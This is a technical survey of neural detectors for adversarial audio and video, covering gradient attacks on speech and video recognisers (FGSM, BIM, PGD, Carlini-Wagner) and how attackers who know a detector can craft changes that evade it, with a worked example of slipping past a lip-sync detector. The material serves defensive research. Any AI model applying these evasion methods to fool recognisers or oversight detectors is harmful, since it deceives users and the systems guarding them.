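# Detection networks against adversarial audio and video, and attacks that take the detector into account

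## Adversarial inputs, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is a recording with a slight alteration calculated to make a neural network give a wrong answer. A person would take the recording for an ordinary one. The network under attack, the recogniser, might be a speech-to-text system, a lip-reading model or a video classifier.

One way to protect a recogniser without changing it is to add a second model, the detector, which scores each recording and flags those that show signs of tampering. A detector that is a trained neural network is called a detection network. Detectors often work well against attackers who don't take them into account. An attacker who knows about the detector and alters the recording to get past both models is much harder to stop. When the recording has both audio and video, this can mean altering both so that they still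 appear to match.

Much of the evidence comes from still images, and work on audio and video has borrowed its definitions and attacks from image research. Audio and video still receive less study. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks on language models that also take in pictures or sound, of which only nine involve audio and four specifically target video.

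A deepfake is a synthetic or doctored recording meant to convince people, for instance that a politician made a speech she never made, whereas an adversarial input is meant to mislead a machine, ideally without people noticing. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of a recording that sounds like an innocuous song to people but contains voice commands that a phone recognises. A forger might also add an adversarial change to a deepfake to get it past an automatic deepfake filter, which is then the recogniser under attack. Backdoor attacks differ from both. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that in these attacks the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model responds to a hidden trigger.

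### The definition, and how to measure a change

Write f for the recogniser, x for the original recording and y for the correct answer. The attacker adds a change d. The altered recording x + d is adversarial if

f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖d‖ is the size of the change under some agreed measure and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a particular wrong answer t and needs f(x + d) = t. For speech the difference matters a good deal. As Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, an attacker gains little by making a system misspell one word of a transcript, so attacks on speech recognisers usually aim at a chosen phrase.

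A recording with sound and picture has two changes and two budgets, one for each stream, and the attacker may spend both.

Three measures of perturbation size recur in the literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so if pixel values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 4 means that no value changes by more than 4. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L0 counts how many values changed. These measures can differ sharply for the same change. Adding 1 to each of 10,000 pixel values gives an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of 100, while adding 100 to a single value gives 100 under both. An L2 budget of 100 therefore permits either change, but an L-infinity budget of 1 permits only the first.

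For sound, Carlini and Wagner express the largest change as a relative loudness in decibels. The loudness of a signal is 20 · log₁₀ of its largest sample value, and the distortion is the loudness of the added noise d minus the loudness of the original clip x. If the loudest sample is 10,000 in the clip and 256 in the noise, the distortion is 20 · log₁₀(256 / 10,000), or about −32 dB. A more negative value means quieter noise, and halving the noise lowers the distortion by another 6 dB. The formula uses only the two peaks, so noise during a pause gets the same value as equally loud noise during a shout, although a listener would hear the first far more easily.

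So the budget is only a rough proxy for whether people would notice the changes. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) attacked sound and picture together. In their word-recognition tests, the changes to the picture stayed imperceptible at every budget they tried, while the changes to the sound became more noticeable as the audio budget grew.

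Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why such small changes have any effect. A single linear unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total shifts by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each value stays at ε however long the input is, but the shift in the total grows with n, and one second of speech at the usual sampling rate has 16,000 values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. Real networks are not linear, and others have disputed whether linearity is the full explanation, but the argument explains why a calculated change can have a much larger effect than a random one.

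### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most attacks calculate the change to the input by adapting the method used to train the network. Training uses the gradient of a loss J, a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong, to find the direction in which to adjust the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient shows whether slightly increasing the value of each pixel or audio sample would raise or lower the loss.

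The simplest attack uses that information once. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

The attack changes every input value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this one step gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%, though people can still read the altered digits.

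FGSM's single large step can overshoot because the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and clips any value outside the budget. They changed each pixel by 1 per step and took ten steps for a budget of 8. On 50,000 test photographs, the iterative attacks found finer changes than FGSM and, at the smaller budgets, fooled the classifier more often.

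Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from many such points. Projection moves an input that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one, which under L-infinity means clipping it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not rule out hard-to-find, isolated inputs with much higher loss, so an adversarial input may exist even if a thorough PGD test doesn't find one.

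Driving a transcription towards a chosen phrase takes more work. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network that outputs, fifty times a second, a probability for each letter. Many different letter-by-letter sequences collapse into the same phrase once the repeats and blanks are gone, so the loss has to add up the probabilities of all of them. (This is the connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, loss, which is also what the network's designers trained it with.) The attack then runs as follows:

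1. Choose a target phrase t and a generous cap on the loudness of the change.
2. Adjust d by gradient descent to make ‖d‖² + c · loss(x + d, t) small, where the constant c sets how much the phrase matters relative to quietness.
3. When the network outputs t, lower the cap and carry on from the current d.
4. Stop when no quieter solution turns up.

They tried to make each of 100 clips transcribe as ten randomly chosen wrong phrases, and counted a success only when the transcript matched the phrase exactly. Every attempt succeeded. The average distortion was −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. A single FGSM step could not do this because the loss fell at first and then levelled off well short of the target phrase.

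To get these results, the attackers used the network's weights and fed it the altered file directly. The recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. However, when Carlini and Wagner included MP3 compression in the optimisation, they got recordings that survived compression, though the change was about 15 dB louder. An attacker who knows about an extra step in the system can often include it in the calculation, but this adds distortion. The same may be true when the extra step is a detector.

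### What a detector adds

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold T, which lets the system refuse to classify it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) defines a detector as a classifier with one additional output, "reject". It counts rejecting an unaltered input as an error; otherwise, a system that rejected every input would be perfectly secure.

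If a high score means "suspicious", the attacker now has to satisfy three conditions at once: f(x + d) is wrong, s(x + d) stays below T, and ‖d‖ stays within the budget. For some other scores, a low value is suspicious. Ma and colleagues, for example, used a synchronisation score, which is a network's measure of how well a soundtrack matches the lip movements in the picture.

A system that refuses an input also needs a fallback. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) considers semi-autonomous systems that would hand control to a person, and a face-recognition gate that would call a guard. How many false alarms such a system can tolerate depends on how burdensome the fallback is.

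Four numbers describe how well a detector separates adversarial clips from clean ones. The detection rate is the share of adversarial clips that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean clips that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are adversarial. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
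|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 100% | 40% | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 0% | 0.75 |

AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial clip scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the adversarial clip scores higher in 22 of the 25 adversarial-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5.

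F1 is highest in the table at the threshold that flags two in five clean clips, which few operators would tolerate. It also depends on how many clean clips the test includes. If there were fifty and the detector flagged the same proportion of them, the F1 in the first row would drop to 0.33. Papers usually test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, but attacks may be far rarer in deployment.

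Real detectors can face worse trade-offs than the invented one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examines ten detection schemes and reports that, on a standard set of small colour photographs, two of them could catch 70% of adversarial images only by also flagging 40% of clean ones. The researchers who proposed those two schemes had made no claims for that set of images.

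### Knowing the recogniser and knowing the detector

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to a model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, and so its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. These terms become ambiguous when there are two models, because the attacker may have full access to the recogniser and none to the detector.

The test that Ma and colleagues ran is white-box only for the recogniser, which is easy to miss. They describe it as white-box and say that the attacker knows the models' parameters, but their attacks optimise only the recogniser's loss. The attacks ignore the detector's synchronisation score, so nothing in them pushed the altered audio and video to stay in sync.

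Carlini and Wagner (2017) sorted attackers by what they know about the detector. A "zero-knowledge" attacker does not know that a detector exists, but may have every weight of the recogniser. A "perfect-knowledge" attacker has the weights of both the recogniser and the detector. A "limited-knowledge" attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and find inputs that defeat it, and those inputs often defeat the original too.

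How much an attacker can realistically know depends on the system. Metzen and colleagues observe that a recogniser often has to return its output to users, including attackers, whereas a detector's output usually stays inside the system. That makes the detector harder to study from outside, but this protection is unreliable if the detector is published, sold as a product or easy to imitate.

An unaware attack (also called "oblivious" or "static") optimises against the recogniser alone, even if the attacker has access to information about the detector. For example, an evaluator who holds the detector's weights but runs plain PGD on the recogniser has run an unaware attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive attacks as "specifically designed to target a given defense", and in a system with a detector, the defence includes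 the detector.

Trained detection networks and adaptive attacks on them date from about the same time. In February 2017, Metzen and colleagues published a detector made by freezing an image classifier and attaching a small network to one of its layers. They trained this network on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images to output the probability that an input was adversarial. When attacks not designed to evade the detector pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, the detector was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

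The researchers then attacked their own detector. At each step of the basic iterative method (BIM), they combined two gradients, one that increased the classifier's error and one that lowered the probability the detector assigned to the image being adversarial. A parameter σ set their relative weight. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell to near chance while the classifier's stayed below 30%, even though no pixel value changed by more than 1 on a 0–255 scale. They then trained the detector against this attack, generating new adversarial images as the detector changed and choosing σ at random each time. The retrained detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every σ they tried, but they tested it against the same kind of attack it had trained on.

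## Experiments with attackers who ignore the detector

In ordinary recordings, lips close when the soundtrack has a "p" or a "b", and consecutive video frames look much alike. An attacker who follows the recogniser's gradient has no reason to preserve these regularities. Some of the resulting changes weaken the match between lips and sound, or make a frame differ unusually from its neighbours. A detector that measures one of these regularities can pick up the disturbance even when people can't see or hear it.

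Adding a small change d to a recording x moves the detector's score from s(x) to roughly s(x) + ∇s(x) · d. An attacker who ignores the detector chooses d to raise the recogniser's loss J, without trying to keep ∇s(x) · d close to zero. Experiments are needed to find out whether the score moves far enough to separate attacked recordings from clean ones.

In the usual experiment, researchers run a standard attack on a recogniser, mix the altered recordings with clean ones and measure how well the detector tells the two apart. A good result shows that this attack leaves a measurable trace, but not that the trace is unavoidable. For each recording, the attack returns only one of the vast number of changes that the perturbation budget allows, and it chooses that change without regard to the detector. Many of the other changes may also fool the recogniser, and some of those might get a detector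 score typical of clean recordings.

### Comparing lips with sound

In 2019, Ma, Petridis and Pantic published what they believed to be the first detector of attacks on audiovisual speech recognition, which transcribes speech from both the soundtrack and video of the speaker's mouth. An earlier audio detector, which compared the transcript of a whole clip with transcripts of its parts, inspired them to look for regularities that an attack would break. They expected adversarial noise in sound and picture to weaken the correlation between the two. They measured that correlation with SyncNet, a network for finding lip-sync errors in video from Chung and Zisserman's *Out of time*.

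SyncNet has one branch for mouth images and another for sound. Each branch turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and matching pictures and sounds should have features that lie close together. Ma and colleagues obtained a score for each clip as follows:

1. Take a window of five video frames and compute its features.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance from these to the features of the sound at every offset up to one second earlier or later.
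3. Do the same for the other windows in the clip.
4. Subtract the smallest distance from the median distance. The result is the synchronisation score, which SyncNet's users call its confidence.

If the distance is 7 at the best offset and the median distance is 14, the score is 14 − 7 = 7. If adversarial noise raises the best distance to 11 and does not change the median, the score drops to 3. Ma and colleagues flagged a clip when its score fell below a threshold.

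The experiments used two collections of video. Lip Reading in the Wild (LRW) consists of BBC clips of more than 1,000 speakers, each clip 1.16 seconds long and centred on one of 500 words. GRID has 33 speakers reading six-word commands such as "place blue at p one again". The recogniser picked a single word for an LRW clip and transcribed the whole sentence for a GRID clip.

The recogniser got 97.2% of clean LRW clips right. The attacks, single-step FGSM and iterative BIM, altered audio and video together at nine combinations of perturbation budgets. The audio budgets are on a scale where samples range from −32,768 to 32,767. The four extreme combinations show the pattern.

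| Audio budget | Picture budget | Accuracy under FGSM | AUC for FGSM | Accuracy under BIM | AUC for BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 38.27% | 0.83 | 0.07% | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 15.20% | 0.98 | 0.07% | 0.78 |
| 256 | 16 | 32.80% | 0.90 | 0.00% | 0.84 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 10.40% | 0.99 | 0.00% | 0.90 |

BIM fooled the recogniser almost every time. (The paper's text gives the highest accuracy under BIM as 7%, but its table gives 0.07%.) It also changed the picture less than FGSM did at the same budgets, so a competent attacker would prefer it. BIM was also harder to detect, which means a detector tested only on FGSM would have looked considerably better than it was.

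Some of BIM's advantage came from how the researchers set it up. They tied the number of steps to the picture budget, which gave five steps at a budget of 4, and each step could change an audio sample by at most 64. No sample could therefore move by more than 320, whatever the audio budget, which is why the AUC barely changed between the first two rows. At a picture budget of 16, BIM had enough steps to use the whole audio budget, so its noise had the same peak as FGSM's. BIM was still harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.99 for FGSM. Its noise was probably quieter on average, because FGSM moves every sample by the full budget, while BIM moves many samples back and forth and leaves them closer to where they started.

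For GRID, Ma and colleagues adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech-to-text systems to alter both the audio and video streams, and ran it for 800 steps towards each of ten randomly chosen sentences. A fully targeted attack succeeded only if it produced the chosen sentence exactly, while a partially targeted one could get up to half of the words wrong. The partial standard is quite lenient on GRID, since every sentence follows the same template and most positions have only four possible words.

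Partially targeted attacks succeeded between 42% and 100% of the time, depending on the budgets, and the detector's AUC was between 0.74 and 0.84. Fully targeted attacks succeeded less often, 77% of the time at the largest budgets and 2% at the smallest, and the AUC rose to between 0.83 and 0.90. Getting every word right took more noise, which made the clips easier to detect. At the largest budgets, for example, the sound distortion rose from −43 dB to −35 dB. The choice of sentence made little difference to detection. At one fixed pair of budgets, the success rate of partially targeted attacks ranged from 62% to 91% across the ten sentences, but the AUC stayed between 0.77 and 0.80.

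The paper defines its success rate as a share of the adversarial clips, so the AUC seems to include clips on which the attack failed. When only 2% of attempts succeed, the AUC mostly measures how well the detector recognizes failed attacks, which matter less to an operator.

These were all unaware attacks, so an attacked clip would have received a high synchronisation score only by luck. Ma and colleagues also compared attacked clips only with untouched ones, without a control group of clips with harmless noise of the same size. Background hiss might lower the synchronisation score too. On LRW, quadrupling the audio budget of FGSM raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.98, which one would expect whether the detector responds to tampering or to noise in general.

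Researchers have since used SyncNet to judge computer-generated lip movements in talking-head video. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) reports that SyncNet is sensitive to how sound and picture are encoded, even when viewers notice no difference. In tests for *KeyFace* (2025), shifting the picture sideways by 75 pixels or rotating it by 20 degrees changed SyncNet's score substantially. A detector built on this score might therefore flag a clean clip because someone had compressed it again or tilted the camera.

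The score can also stay high when sound and picture are clearly out of sync. *UUBench* (2026) explains that the score measures how far the best offset stands out from the median one, and that the best offset need not be zero. When *UUBench* delayed the soundtrack by 320 milliseconds, scores ranged from about 1 to nearly 8. *KeyFace* found that the score hardly moved for delays of up to about 400 milliseconds. A high score therefore means that some alignment of the two streams fits much better than the others, which doesn't establish that they are synchronised.

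### Comparing frames with their neighbours

Detectors for silent video use the similarity between one frame and the next. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, ran a video classifier on each frame separately and compared the labels. In a clean video of someone playing the cello, most frames should get the same label as their neighbours. They called a frame an exception if its label differed from the labels of both the frame before and the frame after, and computed

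α = (number of exception frames) / (number of frames).

The researchers settled on an α of 0.175 as the threshold for calling a video adversarial, equal to seven exceptions in a 40-frame video. A second threshold, at 0.3, separated sparse attacks, which alter only some frames, from dense attacks, which alter them all. Their test videos came from UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 human actions.

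At the chosen threshold, Jia and colleagues reported a precision of 68%, a detection rate of 88% and an F1 of 77%. The paper describes a test set of 500 clean videos and 1,000 adversarial ones. On that set, a detector that flagged every video would have had almost the same precision (67%) and a higher F1 (80%). But the published figures can't all come from that set, because at the lowest threshold in the table, a detection rate of 95% and a precision of 58% would require the detector to flag about 1,640 videos, more than the set contains. If the set instead had equal numbers of clean and adversarial videos, the results at the chosen threshold would imply that the detector flagged about 41% of the clean ones.

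The detector also chose the purification method, which removes the adversarial changes before the video reaches the classifier. For a sparse attack, the system rebuilt the altered frames from their clean neighbours. A dense attack leaves no clean neighbours, so the system ran a denoising network on each frame. On a mixture of clean, sparsely attacked and densely attacked videos, the classifier was right 26% of the time with no defence. Denoising everything raised this to 44%, rebuilding everything to 41%, and letting the detector choose to 48%. Most of the improvement came from purification, and the detector's choice added 4 percentage points over denoising everything.

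Lo and Patel (2020) noted in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* that Jia and colleagues had evaluated their defence only in a black-box setting and that its performance against white-box attacks was unclear.

Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, dispensed with the classifier's labels and trained a detection network on the pixels. PAT stands for pseudo-adversarial training. It starts by computing a "transition frame" from three consecutive frames:

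transition frame = (previous frame + next frame) / 2 − current frame.

Where nothing moves, the three frames are nearly identical and the result is close to zero. Steady motion also largely cancels out. Noise present only in the current frame remains and stands out because the background is gone. When Thakur and Li trained the detector on transition frames, it identified 84% of frames correctly under a sparse attack and 83% under a dense one. When they trained it on the original frames, it identified only 52% and 51% correctly, about the same as guessing.

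Thakur and Li trained PAT's detector without using any attacks. They labelled ordinary transition frames as clean, added random Gaussian noise to them, and labelled the noisy versions as adversarial. They drew a new noise level between 0.0001 and 0.05 for every frame. When they fixed the level at 0.01 instead, the detector was nearly as good against the sparse attack (80%) but much worse against the dense one (65%).

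They tested PAT on UCF-101 and on 20BN-Jester, a collection of webcam videos of hand gestures. They called a video adversarial if the detector flagged at least three of its frames.

| Collection | Attack | Frames detected | Videos detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Sparse (9 of 40 frames) | 83.62% | 92.86% |
| UCF-101 | Dense (all 40 frames) | 83.46% | 88.25% |
| 20BN-Jester | Sparse (4 of 16 frames) | 75.9% | 80.7% |

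If the detector missed frames at random, nearly every densely attacked video would have at least three flagged frames. A video detection rate of 88% suggests that the detector instead misses almost every frame of some videos and flags almost every frame of others.

On UCF-101, the detector trained on random noise had an AUC of 0.94 against a mixture of both attacks. A version trained on real adversarial videos from the same attacks reached 0.998, so random noise was a good but imperfect substitute. Against the sparse attack alone, training on random noise worked better, with an AUC of 0.976 compared with 0.934. In Thakur and Li's comparison with other detectors, PAT matched AdvIT, which also relies on consistency between frames, and did much better than the detector by Jia and colleagues. However, the 77% that Thakur and Li list as that detector's AUC is the same number as the F1 in the original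 paper, so the two detectors' scores may not measure the same thing.

A detector can learn to spot attacks by training on random noise, so much of the trace that attacks leave must be fairly unspecific, a roughness that doesn't belong in smooth video. This helps a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect. But the training also teaches the detector to treat noisy video as adversarial, so it may flag harmless footage from a cheap camera in a dark room.

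An attacker might avoid leaving this trace by adding the same pattern to every frame. In the formula for the transition frame, the pattern would cancel out, because it changes the average of the two neighbours by exactly as much as it changes the current frame. Fooling the classifier with a fixed pattern might be harder or require a larger budget. Thakur and Li report no test against attackers who know about PAT.

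### Trained detectors meeting unfamiliar attacks

A detector trained on examples of attacks may learn what adversarial recordings have in common, or only what one attack's output looks like. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) tested which of these happens in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*. A speaker verification system compares a new recording with a stored sample of someone's voice to decide whether the speaker is the same person. An attacker might alter a recording to pass as someone else, or to make the system reject the genuine speaker.

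Their detection network had four convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, followed by a layer that summarised these patterns over the whole utterance. It took the same kind of acoustic features as the verification system, and the attacks altered these features directly rather than the sound wave. For each attack setting, the researchers assembled about 4,500 clean and 4,500 adversarial utterances, then trained the detector on 30 speakers and tested it on ten others.

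The experiments used two attacks. BIM changes all the features a little at each step. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes one feature at a time, always the one with the largest effect on the output, for up to 300 steps. The results below include the equal error rate. This is the detector's error rate when its threshold is set so that the share of adversarial recordings it misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags. A perfect detector has an equal error rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

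| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | BIM | 99.83% | 0.18% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 99.44% | 0.46% |
| JSMA | BIM | 57.73% | 10.15% |
| BIM | JSMA | 48.61% | 50.55% |
| Both | BIM | 99.48% | 0.46% |
| Both | JSMA | 99.09% | 0.92% |

The detector trained on BIM was nearly perfect on that attack but useless against JSMA. The detector trained on JSMA transferred partially to BIM. It gave most BIM recordings higher scores than clean ones, with an equal error rate of 10%, but its threshold was wrong for BIM, so its accuracy was only 58%. A defender could correct the threshold after collecting some BIM recordings, but that would not help against the first ones. Training on both attacks solved the problem for those two, and Li and colleagues suggested training on as many known methods as possible. They left open how well that would work against a new attack.

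The size of the changes used in training also mattered. A detector trained on the smallest BIM changes (a budget of 0.3 in feature units) caught larger ones just as well, but one trained on a budget of 2.0 had an accuracy of 48.61% on the smallest changes. The same figure appears for JSMA in the table and once more elsewhere in the results, which suggests that the detector called every recording clean in all three cases. Even the smallest changes raised the verification system's equal error rate from about 6% to 40%.

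Switching to a different verification system harmed detection less. Li and colleagues attacked three systems with different designs and trained a detector on the adversarial recordings from each. When detectors were tested on recordings from another system, accuracy fell to 72% in the worst case, but the equal error rate was only 6.27%, so the main fault was again a misplaced threshold.

Four years later, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, reported much better transfer. Speaker identification picks the speaker from a list of known people. They passed each recording through a denoiser, subtracted the result from the original to estimate the adversarial noise, and trained a classifier on that estimate. With recordings from four attacks on four different recognisers, the detector reached an AUC of 0.961. They then retrained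 the classifier four times, leaving out a different attack each time. On clean recordings and the omitted attack, the AUC was 0.983 for FGSM, 0.980 and 0.956 for two versions of PGD, and 0.916 for an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

According to the abstract, performance drops by at most 0.03 on unknown attacks, but the result for the Carlini-Wagner attack is 0.045 below the overall figure of 0.961. This comparison is rough because 0.961 is an average over all four attacks. The attacks left out of training were also fairly similar to those left in. All four follow the recogniser's gradient and change the whole recording at once, and when one version of PGD was left out, the other was still in the training data. Li and colleagues had tested a larger difference, training on an attack that changes the whole input slightly and testing on one that changes a few parts of it a lot, and found that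 detection collapsed.

Joshi and colleagues also trained classifiers to work out where an adversarial recording came from. One identified the correct attack among eight variants 86% of the time, and another identified the correct recogniser among four 72% of the time. The trace an attack leaves is therefore quite specific to the procedure that made the recording. This helps in investigating an attack afterwards, but it also explains how a detector can do very well by learning only features of particular attacks, which a new attack need not share.

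### Detectors that need no examples of attacks

One response is to train the detector without any attacks. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (2023), an overview of defences, describes a group of anomaly detection methods in which the detector learns what is normal for clean recordings and flags any recording that differs. Several of these methods process the recording and check how much the verification score changes, because the score should change little if the recording is clean and a lot if it is adversarial.

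Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, look for anomalies in an unusual place. They call the trace a "temporal imprint", but the time in question is that of the recogniser's training, and has nothing to do with the order of sounds or frames in a recording. Training a network takes many passes through the data, called epochs, and developers normally throw away all but the final model. The detector, TRAIT, requires them to keep a copy from each epoch. It then works like this:

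1. Run the recording through the final model f_K and through each earlier copy f₁, f₂, and so on.
2. For each earlier copy, compute a loss that measures how far its answer is from the final model's answer. Nobody knows the correct answer for a new recording, so the final model's answer stands in for it.
3. Compress the resulting series of losses with a small network and convert it into frequencies with a Fourier transform.
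4. Flag the recording if the outcome lies outside the region that clean recordings occupy.

The defender needs only clean examples to set this up, typically about 1,000, and chooses in advance what share of clean inputs the detector may reject. As training proceeds, the losses for clean and adversarial recordings tend to settle in different patterns, with the clearest differences in the early epochs. The approach relies on these differences, which are hard to see in the raw losses. In a test on images, TRAIT caught 98% of adversarial inputs at a 1% false positive rate, but only 9% without the compression and the Fourier transform.

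For sound, Gao and colleagues tested TRAIT on a network that recognises spoken digits. TRAIT detected more than 97% of adversarial recordings from six white-box attacks, including FGSM, BIM, PGD and JSMA, with the false positive rate set at 0.5%, a much stricter setting than in the older studies. The same detector handled both BIM and JSMA, two very different attacks between which detection had not transferred in the experiments by Li and colleagues. However, recognising ten digits is far simpler than transcribing speech.

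A harder test used SMACK, an attack that alters the prosody (rhythm and intonation) of speech instead of adding faint noise. It fooled DeepSpeech 2, a speech-to-text network, in 88% of attempts, and TRAIT detected about 96% of the successful ones at a preset false positive rate of 1%. However, the researchers trained DeepSpeech 2 on the LibriSpeech collection of speech and made the adversarial clips from a different collection, Common Voice. Unless the detector's clean examples also came from Common Voice, TRAIT may have partly detected the difference between the collections rather than the attack.

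Unlike Ma, Jia, Thakur and their colleagues, Gao and colleagues also tested informed attackers, but only on images. They gave the attacker all the saved copies of an image classifier and added a term to the attack that penalised differences between the loss histories of the altered and original images. When they enforced a close match, the attack succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 76% under a looser limit, and TRAIT still caught 95% of the adversarial images, with a false positive rate of 2.4%.

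The attack in this test was FGSM, which takes a single step. One step gives the attacker little chance of finding a change that fools the final model and also reproduces the original's history across about a hundred earlier models. The added term was also indirect, because it pushed the whole history towards that of one particular image, while evading the detector only requires a history somewhere in the region for clean images. An attacker with the complete detector could instead follow the gradient of its anomaly score and take as many steps as needed.

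## Theory: attacking both networks at once, and how hard detection is

An attacker who takes the detector into account has a constrained optimisation problem to solve. For a recording with sound xₐ and picture xᵥ, the attacker looks for a change dₐ to the sound and a change dᵥ to the picture such that

- the recogniser errs: f(xₐ + dₐ, xᵥ + dᵥ) ≠ y;
- the detector accepts the recording: s(xₐ + dₐ, xᵥ + dᵥ) < T;
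- both changes stay within budget: ‖dₐ‖ ≤ εₐ and ‖dᵥ‖ ≤ εᵥ.

For a synchronisation score, where low values are suspicious, the second condition becomes s > T.

Gradient methods maximise a single number, so the attacker has to combine these conditions into one objective. One option is a weighted sum, the recogniser's loss minus λ times the detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues argue that an objective should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack, and a weighted sum is not. Suppose the detector flags scores above 0.5 and λ is 5. One change gives a loss of 10 and a detector score of 0.9, and another gives a loss of 3 and a score of 0.4. Both fool the recogniser. The sums are 5.5 and 1, so even a perfect optimiser would choose the first change, which the detector flags, over the second, which would have succeeded.

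One consistent objective is the smaller of two margins: how far the highest-scoring wrong answer is above the right one, and how far the detector's score is below its threshold. This objective is positive only when the attack succeeds against both networks. If a researcher tests a detector with an inconsistent objective, the attack may fail because of the objective, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the detector stopped it.

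### What has to match

It would be easy to think that, to fool a detector that compares sound with picture, the two changes must resemble each other. They need not, and it is hard to see how they could, since one is a list of adjustments to sound samples and the other a grid of adjustments to pixels. What must still match is the altered sound and the altered picture, as the detector measures them. In the detector by Ma and colleagues, that measure is SyncNet's distance between the features of the two streams,

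‖φₐ(xₐ + dₐ) − φᵥ(xᵥ + dᵥ)‖,

where φₐ and φᵥ stand for its sound and picture branches. The attacker has to keep this distance small at some offset between the streams.

An attacker can fool both the recogniser and the detector in several ways. One is to leave the picture alone and find a change to the sound that fools the recogniser but hardly moves the sound features. Another is to let the sound features move and change the picture so that its features move by the same amount. A faint speckle around the mouth would do, even if it looked wrong to a person, as long as SyncNet's picture branch responded to it as it does to closing lips. Because the synchronisation score is the median distance minus the smallest one, the attacker can also keep it high by pushing the median up.

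Another formulation leaves the detector out of the objective. The attacker picks a clean recording with a different correct answer and alters the original until its features at some inner layer of the network match those of the clean recording. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors. If a detector accepts the clean recording's features, it should also accept a close copy of them. For an audiovisual clip, the attacker could copy both the sound and picture features of one clean clip, since these already match each other.

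### A linear example

A toy system with four features lets us calculate exactly how much harder the detector's condition makes the attack. Two features, a₁ and a₂, describe the sound, and two, v₁ and v₂, describe the picture. For example, a₁ could be the strength of the burst in a "p", and v₁ could be how firmly the lips close.

The attacker changes the four features by a vector d with Euclidean length at most 1. This raises the recogniser's score for a wrong answer by w · d, where w = (3, 1, 1, 1). The detector measures the mismatch a₁ − v₁, which is zero in the clean recording and changes by u · d, where u = (1, 0, −1, 0).

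The unaware attacker moves along w. Because w has length √12, the change is w / √12, which raises the recogniser's score by √12, or 3.46. The change also creates a mismatch of (3 − 1) / √12, or 0.58.

To avoid the mismatch, the attacker removes from w the part that lies along u:

w − ((w · u) / (u · u)) u = (3, 1, 1, 1) − (2/2)(1, 0, −1, 0) = (2, 1, 2, 1).

This vector has length √10. A perturbation of the same size along it raises the recogniser's score by 3.16 and leaves a₁ − v₁ at zero. To get back to an increase of 3.46 while still evading the detector, the attacker needs a perturbation √12 / √10 ≈ 1.095 times as large, or about 9.5% larger.

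| Attack | Change to (a₁, a₂, v₁, v₂) | Rise in recogniser's score | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams, unaware | (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29) | 3.46 | 0.58 |
| Both streams, evading | (0.63, 0.32, 0.63, 0.32) | 3.16 | 0 |
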